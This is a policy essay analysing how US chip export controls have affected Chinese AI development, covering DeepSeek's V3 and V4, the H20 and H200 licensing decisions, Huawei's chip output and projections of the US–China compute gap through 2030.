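As hardware gets cheaper and algorithms improve, reaching a given performance takes less money, so more developers can do it. This is called the access effect. The same money also buys better performance, which is called the performance effect. DeepSeek's V3 is an example of the access effect, and most commentary on it overlooked the performance effect.

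Suppose a new method makes training three times as efficient, and one developer has 2,000 chips while another has 100,000. The first can now do what used to take 6,000 chips, and the second can do what used to take 300,000:

$$\frac{3 \times 100{,}000}{3 \times 2{,}000} = 50.$$

The larger developer still has 50 times as much effective compute. The smaller one can reproduce some older models, but the larger one can build a model that nobody could build before. Heim and Huang applied this reasoning to V3 and wrote that Americans should be glad DeepSeek had used 2,000 H800s rather than 200,000 of Nvidia's newest chips.

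How much a ratio of 50 is worth depends on how capability grows with compute. Ho and colleagues' central figures put the difference at

$$0.168 \times \ln 50 \approx 0.66$$

units on their scale, slightly more than the 0.56 units between OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. This supports Heim, because on such a curve the gap stays the same size however many efficiency gains the two developers share. It also shows how modest the gap is. Fifty times the training compute buys a lead of about one generation of models.

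Amodei made the same argument in terms of spending. He wrote that a more intelligent model is so valuable that companies put whatever they save through efficiency into training a smarter one. In early 2025, after R1's release, the four largest buyers of data centres announced that they would raise their spending by nearly 50% that year, according to Allen's CSIS report. This fits Amodei's argument, but it reflects what those companies expected from compute, and they could have been wrong.

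### What the lead depends on

In the worked example, extra compute keeps producing better results, but Pilz and colleagues point out that some tasks have a ceiling. Software for reading handwritten digits has been more than 99% accurate since the early 2000s, so a developer with more chips has nothing left to gain, and everyone else catches up. A practical ceiling can come much sooner, as with a content filter that already detects most harmful phrases. Heim's argument is therefore strongest for models at the frontier and weak for routine uses. Direct contests such as financial trading are an exception, because even a very small advantage can win most of the reward.

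The example also assumes that both developers have the new method. If only the smaller one had it, the ratio would fall from 50 to about 17. With V3, American firms had access to the new methods because DeepSeek published them in detail, and Allen reported that these firms were already adapting them. Leading American companies publish much less, so most of the open sharing benefited them. But a technique for coping with slow links between chips helps a company less if its links are fast.

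Lin and Heim allow that American companies may already have made similar discoveries and kept them private, in which case DeepSeek's publications gave those companies little. If the larger developer already had a method that gave a threefold gain, the effective ratio would have been 150 to 1 before DeepSeek found the method and 50 to 1 afterwards. V3 would then be an example of a Chinese company closing a gap in software, which is closer to what the critics said. But if Gundlach and colleagues are right that the most important methods work best at large scale, the ratio could grow even when both sides have the same method.

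The access effect matters most for capabilities that are dangerous in themselves. A model that can help someone design a biological weapon is no less dangerous because another country has a better model. Pilz and colleagues expect the largest developers to discover such capabilities first and smaller ones to reproduce them later. The largest developers could use the time in between to build defences, for example by finding and fixing software vulnerabilities. Pilz and colleagues doubt that this would work in fields such as biotechnology, where attack may be much easier than defence.

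The delay may not be long. If efficiency improves threefold each year, a developer with a fiftieth of the leader's compute can match the leader's old result after about 3.6 years without adding chips, or after 2.2 years if it improves sixfold. *The Closing Window* (2026), which reviews ways of restraining advanced AI, cites estimates of up to 60-fold a year and warns that developers could eventually train dangerous models on clusters too small to monitor.

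Heim concedes most of this. He and Huang wrote that AI capabilities "will inevitably diffuse" and that controls give governments time, which they should use to prepare defences. He and the critics therefore agree that restricting chips cannot permanently keep a particular capability out of China, but they disagree about whether a lead of a year or two is worth having.

### Reasoning models and the H20

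Companies also need chips to run their models after training, and reasoning models increased that need. Models like o1 and R1 give better answers when they run for longer, so a company's compute affects the quality of each answer as well as the number of users it can serve. On the Just Security podcast, Heim used the example of OpenAI's deep research, a tool that reads many documents and writes a report. A company with fewer chips could offer something similar, but its version would read fewer documents, run for less time and serve fewer people.

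Developers also need this kind of compute during training, because in reinforcement learning the model generates many attempted solutions, which uses chips in the same way as answering users.

But reasoning models were cheap to make at first. Amodei thought R1 had probably cost very little to produce once DeepSeek had V3, because everyone was at an early stage and raising spending from $100,000 to $1 million brought huge gains. Heim also said the approach used compute fairly efficiently and noted that even university researchers were contributing. In early 2025, then, reasoning models made it easier for a Chinese company to match American test scores, but they were more expensive to offer to many people. Amodei expected the advantage in matching scores to disappear quickly as companies increased their spending on reinforcement learning to hundreds of millions of dollars and more.

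This is why Heim wanted the H20 restricted. Lin and Heim put the H100's computing performance at 6.7 times the H20's, a serious handicap for the H20 in training. If training speed scaled in proportion to total computing performance, training V3 on 2,048 H20s would have taken DeepSeek more than a year instead of 57 days. Finishing in 57 days would have taken about 13,700 H20s, fewer than the 30,000 that SemiAnalysis thought DeepSeek had. Training a model like V3 on H20s would therefore have been harder but probably not impossible.

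The handicap is much smaller in deployment, where memory is often the bottleneck. Heim and Huang named long-document work, training-data generation and reinforcement learning as tasks limited more by memory than by processing power. Lin and Heim added that selling the H20 undermined the December 2024 restrictions on high-bandwidth memory, because the chip comes with that memory already installed. Amodei also wanted the H20 banned.

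The advice follows from Heim's view that controls are meant to limit how much AI China can use. For that goal, the H20 was probably the most important chip still on sale. It would be much less of a concern if the only goal were to stop China from training a frontier model.

### Whether scarcity made DeepSeek efficient

Even if efficiency doesn't replace chips, the controls might have helped China by forcing its engineers to become more efficient. Villasenor had argued this at Brookings, and Angela Zhang, a law professor whom Allen quotes, wrote that the United States had "inadvertently spurred" Chinese innovation. People with no evident wish to end the controls partly agreed. John Bansemer and Kyle Miller of Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) thought that limited compute had "likely catalysed some of these innovations", as quoted in CSET's *DeepSeek's release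 of an open-weight frontier AI model*. Heim's RAND colleagues Carter Price and Brien Alkire thought that the pressure to optimise had lowered the cost of both training and running Chinese models, according to RAND's newsletter *What DeepSeek Means for AI Competition* (2025).

Lin and Heim answered that efficiency gains are a normal part of AI development. American companies also work within fixed computing budgets and keep producing smaller, cheaper models. This is a good reply to the claim that the controls created DeepSeek's efficiency, especially if V3 was only keeping up with the trend. Barnett (2025) gives it some support in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, where he counted 17 innovations behind V3's pre-training, only five of them developed by DeepSeek. Most of V3's efficiency therefore came from other people's research, much of which had nothing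 to do with the controls. The reply works less well against Price and Alkire, who described what Chinese firms chose to work on. DeepSeek's effort to get around the H800's slow links is hard to explain without the rule that made them slow.

Lin and Heim also argued that a scarcity of compute limits experiments, and that if having less compute led to better innovation, poor start-ups would lead AI instead of companies that had invested over $500 million in chips. That comparison shows that a lot of compute is a great advantage overall, but not that scarcity has no effect on efficiency, because poor start-ups usually lack money, data and experienced staff as well. DeepSeek, by contrast, had thousands of advanced chips and a rich parent company. One would expect scarcity to help most at a firm like that, where the limit on compute is tight but not crippling.

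Barnett's main result also counts against the idea that chip shortages hold back discovery. He looked at 36 innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and estimated how much compute researchers had reported using to develop each one. A limit of eight H100s would have ruled out only about half of them. The experiments in the original transformer paper ran on a single machine with eight much older chips. He concluded that export controls "are unlikely to slow rates of AI algorithmic progress in rival states".

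Barnett's method leaves out failed experiments, later tests at larger scale and anything that companies kept secret, so the true requirements were higher. They are also growing, and if the trend continues, the typical innovation in 2028 will need hardware equivalent to about 1,000 H100s. But China has far more than that. Heim and Huang had suggested that DeepSeek needed a great many chips to learn how to use fewer. Barnett's evidence makes that plausible for some of DeepSeek's methods but doubtful as a general rule.

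Lin and Heim's remaining reply was that the controls had not yet had time to work. Amodei wrote that DeepSeek was not substantially shorter of chips than American companies were. If so, scarcity cannot explain much of its success. But the H800's slow links constrained DeepSeek from the start, even if the number of chips did not.

The disagreement inside RAND is smaller than it looks. Lin and Heim accept that scarcity "may incentivize efficiency innovations", and Price and Alkire's point does not imply that China benefited overall. Nobody has shown that the extra efficiency was worth more than the chips Chinese companies went without. Five innovations, most of which American companies could copy within weeks, are unlikely to make up for those missing chips.

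Allen adds that the export controls also helped DeepSeek's American competitors, an effect the critics leave out. Nvidia could not make enough chips to meet demand, so any it did not sell to China went to other customers, most of them American. This hardly applied while Chinese firms could still buy H800s freely. After October 2023, the restrictions gave DeepSeek's engineers a reason to economise, but they also left more chips for the companies DeepSeek was trying to catch.

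## What happened to Chinese AI and its chip supply after early 2025

The controls China faced after January 2025 differed from those Heim had asked for. The Trump administration stopped sales of the H20 in April 2025, then licensed them again that August in return for 15% of the revenue. In December it agreed to let China buy the H200, which has the H100's processing power and more memory, but restrictions in both countries held up the purchases. Chinese firms could also legally rent Nvidia chips in foreign data centres until November 2026, when a Commerce Department rule restricted this.

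### Heim on the H20, and the H200 decision

In August 2025, on the ChinaTalk podcast episode *EMERGENCY POD*, Heim called the H20 ban "a big success" and argued against reversing it. He worried more about the number of chips than their quality. Huawei was making about 200,000 Ascend chips that year, according to the US commerce secretary, while Nvidia was forecast to sell China a million H20s. Heim said that taking a share of the revenue did nothing for national security, though he would have accepted the sales in exchange for a large enough security concession from Beijing.

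Supporters of the sales hoped to keep Chinese companies dependent on Nvidia and deprive Huawei of customers. Heim thought China would build up its chip industry anyway, because its government sees this as an existential priority and demand for phone chips also pushes its chipmakers to improve. If the United States wanted to give Chinese firms computing power, he preferred renting it to them through American cloud companies, which would keep some control over who used it.

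CNAS (2026), drawing on Heim's earlier analysis among other sources, calculated that the January 2026 rule would let China buy up to 850,000 H200s. Together, those chips would have nearly four times the processing power of all the H20s China had imported by April 2025, on Epoch AI's estimate. According to IAPS's *Assessing Outcomes of H200 Exports to China*, buying the maximum allowed would raise China's total processing power by more than 250% over its projected level for 2026.

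But David Peters, a Commerce Department enforcement official, told a House committee that as far as he knew Nvidia had not yet sold any H200s in China, according to Newswav's *No Nvidia H200 AI chips sold in China despite eased US rules*. CSIS's *Export Controls* attributes the lack of shipments to restrictions by both governments. In Bloomberg's *China Is ‘Rejecting’ H200, Outfoxing US Strategy, Sacks Says* (2025), the White House adviser David Sacks says that China was rejecting the chip in favour of its own. Some of China's shortage in 2026 was therefore probably Beijing's choice, and the shortage's effects should not all be attributed to American controls.

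### How far Chinese models trail

Heim had predicted that China would probably match American models in 2025. DeepSeek released its next major model, V4, in April 2026. ChinaTalk's *DeepSeek V4* quotes the company's engineers as saying it was "3 to 6 months behind" the best models. ChinaTalk's writers thought the gap felt larger, although V4 led the freely downloadable Chinese models.

Allen had put DeepSeek about half a year behind in early 2025, so the lag had hardly changed in 15 months. This is awkward for both sides, because the lag should have shrunk if the controls had been speeding up Chinese progress, as Villasenor suggested, and grown if they had begun to slow it. But the difference in ability can grow even when the lag in months stays the same, because half a year represents more progress when the best models are improving faster.

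Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot had released by the summer of 2026, is better evidence of parity. Western commentators described it as a frontier-class model (Cunningham 2026, *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims*). That August, *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues 2026) rated China and a group of countries it calls the G7+ as equal in AI models, but the G7+ as dominant in chips and cloud computing. This is close to the combination Heim had forecast.

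K3 also weakens one of his arguments. It has 2.8 trillion parameters but uses only 104 billion for each token. Moonshot has not published the amount of training data, so Cunningham assumed 35 trillion tokens and estimated that 50,000 of Nvidia's recent GB300 chips could in theory finish the pre-training in about five days. At that rate, a company with 90 days to spare would need only

$$\frac{50{,}000 \times 5}{90} \approx 2{,}800 \text{ chips}.$$

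Heim and Huang had expected the controls to hurt China's best models once the next generation needed 100,000 chips. Pre-training a model like K3 does not yet need that many. The estimate leaves out experiments and reinforcement learning, and Cunningham thinks the final run may account for a fifth or less of the programme's total compute. Any shortage would therefore do more damage in those stages than in pre-training.

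### DeepSeek's shortage and the delay to V4

DeepSeek's announcement of V4 supports Heim's prediction that China would struggle with deployment. The company had blamed cyberattacks for its outages in early 2025, but a footnote in the V4 announcement said that "constraints on high-end compute" limited its service for V4-Pro, the larger of the two versions. DeepSeek expected to cut the price significantly once Huawei's Ascend 950 systems shipped in volume later in the year. A Chinese technology blogger, in a post translated by ChinaTalk, described the same limit on another Chinese model, GLM-5.1.

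The chip shortage does less to limit the spread of Chinese models than Heim's argument implies. In his April essay, *Chinese AI Will Match America's*, Heim listed weaker influence abroad among the disadvantages of having little compute. But DeepSeek let anyone download V4 and run it on their own chips. In *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models*, Bresnick (2026) argues that American chips and cloud services help these models spread. DeepSeek gains influence this way without using its own chips, but much of the revenue goes to whoever runs the model.

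V4 also came late, 16 months after V3. The Chinese news outlet 36Kr reported that DeepSeek had a fairly serious training failure in mid-2025 while adapting its work to different chips. It attributed V4's delay to the move from Nvidia's training software to Huawei's and to changes in how DeepSeek made decisions. DeepSeek also postponed work on generating images and other media, mainly because it was short of compute and cash.

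According to ChinaTalk, DeepSeek was under more pressure than other Chinese companies to prove that domestic chips worked, which probably led to the failed run. DeepSeek's competitors used smuggled chips or rented Nvidia chips abroad. DeepSeek eventually trained V4 on Nvidia chips too, though Cunningham cites a Reuters report that it did some of the training on Ascend chips.

The controls gave DeepSeek a reason to attempt the move, so they are partly responsible for the delay. But the company also lost important researchers to Tencent, ByteDance and other firms, and Liang had not built a large business to pay for new models. He reportedly refused one potential investor's demand for a 20% stake. The delay is some evidence that the controls slowed DeepSeek, but much weaker evidence that they slowed Chinese AI as a whole.

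### What Huawei's chips can do

The critics' best evidence is what Chinese companies have done with domestic chips. According to a leaked transcript of a July 2026 meeting with investors, Liang said that DeepSeek had an allocation of about 16,000 Huawei chips, which he considered equivalent to 4,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation after the H100. Cunningham estimated that such a fleet could process roughly 11–17 trillion tokens a day if it ran mostly V4-Flash, the smaller version of V4, or 3.1–4.8 trillion if it ran only V4-Pro. Estimated demand from DeepSeek's paying customers was 3–10 trillion tokens a day.

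Huawei's chips could therefore plausibly handle DeepSeek's commercial traffic as long as most customers accept the smaller model. This fits DeepSeek's April notice, which covered only V4-Pro. Cunningham thinks the same chips could also do much of the post-training, but he found no proof that they were used for V4's pre-training.

The delivery company Meituan went further. It said it had trained its LongCat 2.0 model on more than 50,000 domestic chips. LongCat has 1.6 trillion parameters, of which it uses about 48 billion for each token. Multiplying parameters used by tokens by six, the standard approximation, gives

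$$6 \times (48 \times 10^{9}) \times (35 \times 10^{12}) \approx 1.0 \times 10^{25}$$

operations, about three times as many as the same formula gives for V3. Cunningham considers Meituan's account technically feasible and consistent. This contradicts any claim that China needs Nvidia chips to train a large modern model.

The run was probably much less efficient than V3's. Cunningham estimates that it took about 1.7 million chip-days, while DeepSeek's reported hours for V3's pre-training come to 111,000. Allowing for LongCat's greater computation, one H800 did the work of about

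$$\frac{1{,}700{,}000 / 111{,}000}{3} \approx 5$$

of Meituan's chips. This is only a rough guide, because Cunningham's figure assumes that the chips ran at 30% of their theoretical speed and Meituan has not published the real one. LongCat also performs below the leading models, at about the level of Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite.

The chips also may not have been fully domestic. They had less memory than an H800, so Cunningham thought they were in the class of Huawei's Ascend 910B. TechInsights had found a die probably made by TSMC in the 910B. If Meituan used chips from the same supply, LongCat partly reflects the TSMC leak and is weaker evidence of what Chinese factories can make.

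Heim estimated in his April essay that matching 100,000 of Nvidia's B200s might take 300,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910Cs. Cunningham's figures show that this ratio depends heavily on the task.

| Comparison | Ascend chips needed to match one Nvidia chip |
|---|---|
| Heim: 910C and B200 | 3 |
| Cunningham: memory, 950DT and GB300 | about 2 |
| Cunningham: raw computation and delivered deployment | 3–5 |
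| Cunningham: delivered training, 910C or 950DT and GB300 | 8–10 |

The ratio is higher in training because Huawei's clusters lose more time to failures and to communication between chips. The GB300 is newer than the B200, but that is probably not the main reason, since Cunningham also estimates that, on paper, about three 910Cs match one Blackwell chip at higher numerical precision. Heim's figure therefore understated Huawei's disadvantage in training but was about right for deployment.

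Huawei's larger problem is volume. Feith told Congress in June 2026 that Huawei would probably produce only 1–2% as much advanced AI computing power as the United States that year, citing the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank. CFR's *China's AI Chip Deficit* puts Huawei at 4% of Nvidia's output, but only by assuming that Huawei makes two million chips. ChinaTalk cites a Reuters report that Huawei planned to ship 750,000 of its new Ascend 950PR chips.

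Even so, a few companies could train strong models on domestic chips. Cunningham estimates that a developer would need 50,000 to 100,000 Ascend 950-generation chips for most of a year to run a programme on the scale of K3. That is a small part of Huawei's planned output, though other customers need those chips to run their models. This fits Heim's comparison with a manufacturer that can still make one flagship product. The critics are also right that Chinese hardware is improving. Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* finds that Chinese chips' memory speed has grown by about 24% a year since 2017 and is catching up with that of Western chips.

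### Nvidia chips by other routes

The developers of most leading Chinese models still had access to American technology, so those models do not show what China can do without it. In *No Red Flags*, Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) estimate that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts of power ended up in China. That is about 65 times what Cunningham thinks 16,000 Huawei chips would draw.

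Their estimate relies partly on private data, but public trade statistics also support it. China reports importing 75 times as much server equipment from Taiwan, by value, as Taiwan reports exporting to China. Some difference is normal, because China records where goods were made and Taiwan records where it ships them. The average price of the servers arriving through Malaysia and Indonesia, $350,000–450,000 each, is harder to explain because it is far too high for ordinary servers.

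Chinese companies also obtained chips through gaps in the law. In June, Trump officials feared that Chinese companies had bought banned chips through foreign subsidiaries (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump officials fear a loophole let Chinese firms buy Nvidia Blackwells*). By August, after K3 had drawn attention to remote access, a US agency was mapping how Chinese companies rented Nvidia chips abroad (Stanciuc, 2026, *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips*).

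Asia Society's *America's Technology Siege Is Working* argues that the controls are working as intended when they force Chinese companies to use inferior hardware or rent chips abroad. The argument is stronger for inferior hardware than for rentals. A company that rents Nvidia's best chips may pay more and risk losing access, but it can train the same model as if it owned them. While renting was legal and easy, the controls limited which chips China owned much more than which chips its developers could use.

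The November 2026 rule is a cleaner test, because it changed access to chips quickly while companies' money and staff stayed much the same. Kok, Yew and Ng (2026) report in *Jensen Huang is back, but China’s AI chip crunch is far from over* that within days, Tencent and Alibaba were warning of delays and possible cuts to their expansion plans. These are only warnings, but they suggest that chip supply, and not just weak demand or caution, was limiting at least the two largest firms.

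Chinese developers also use distillation, which means training on the outputs of American models. Parekh (2026), in *AI: China’s Growing US Tech Eclipse*, lists it with smuggling and renting as one of three American supports that kept Chinese models close to the frontier. Because distillation spares Chinese developers some of the research that American developers had to do, a small gap in quality is weak evidence that efficiency has replaced compute. But the simplest criticism of the controls still applies, since China had the models either way. Tao (2026), in *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives*, cites a CNBC report that limiting both chips and distillation could widen the gap through 2027.

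Money is the other main explanation for China's smaller supply. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* says Alibaba plans to invest over $53 billion in AI over three years, while Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft plan to invest $650 billion in 2026 alone. On average, each American company would spend about nine times as much per year as Alibaba. Some of that difference would exist without the controls, as Miller argued in 2024. But the controls can also reduce spending, because companies have less reason to raise money for chips they cannot buy.

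### The compute gap to 2030

The size of the US lead over China in computing power depends on whether one counts new chips or all the chips in use. The Institute for Progress estimated that, without exports or smuggling, the United States would have 21–49 times as much of the computing power produced in 2026 as China. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on 2 December 2026, compares all the computing power installed in the United States with all that is available to Chinese firms, and puts the ratio at about six or seven to one in 2027 unless enforcement tightens. China's older chips and its access to foreign ones explain much of the difference between the two estimates, which supports Heim's view that controls act slowly.

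Rhodium Group modelled two policies. In one, the US government lets Chinese firms rent computing power through large American cloud companies. In the other, it enforces limits on remote access and smuggling and withdraws the H200 licences. The results also depend on how quickly China expands its own chip production.

| US policy | US lead in 2027 | US lead in 2030 if Chinese production grows slowly | US lead in 2030 if it grows quickly |
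|---|---|---|---|
| Renting through American companies | 7 to 1 | 5 to 1 | 3 to 1 |
| Strict enforcement | 12 to 1 | 17 to 1 | 5 to 1 |

The first policy resembles the one that Heim favored in 2025 over chip sales. By these estimates, it would shrink the American lead in compute, which he considers decisive. He would have to argue either that control over the rented chips justifies a smaller lead or that the number of chips Chinese firms can rent should be limited.

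Villasenor warns that the controls speed up China's own chip industry, and the table shows how much that would matter. If Chinese production grows at the same pace under both policies, strict enforcement leaves the United States with a much larger lead in 2030. But if production grows quickly only because of strict enforcement, the lead in 2030 is five to one under either policy, and strict enforcement helps the United States only before then.

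CSIS's *Export Controls* agrees with critics that the controls induced China to accelerate its drive for self-sufficiency. Heim answered that China would pursue self-sufficiency regardless. The H200 episode partly supports him, because Beijing kept favouring domestic chips when better American ones were on offer. By then, however, China had been through three years of controls and had good reason to expect more. Rapid growth in domestic chip production is also far from assured. According to the Asia Society, SMIC's most advanced process costs 40–50% more than TSMC's equivalent, and its yield, the share of chips that work, is only about a third of TSMC's.
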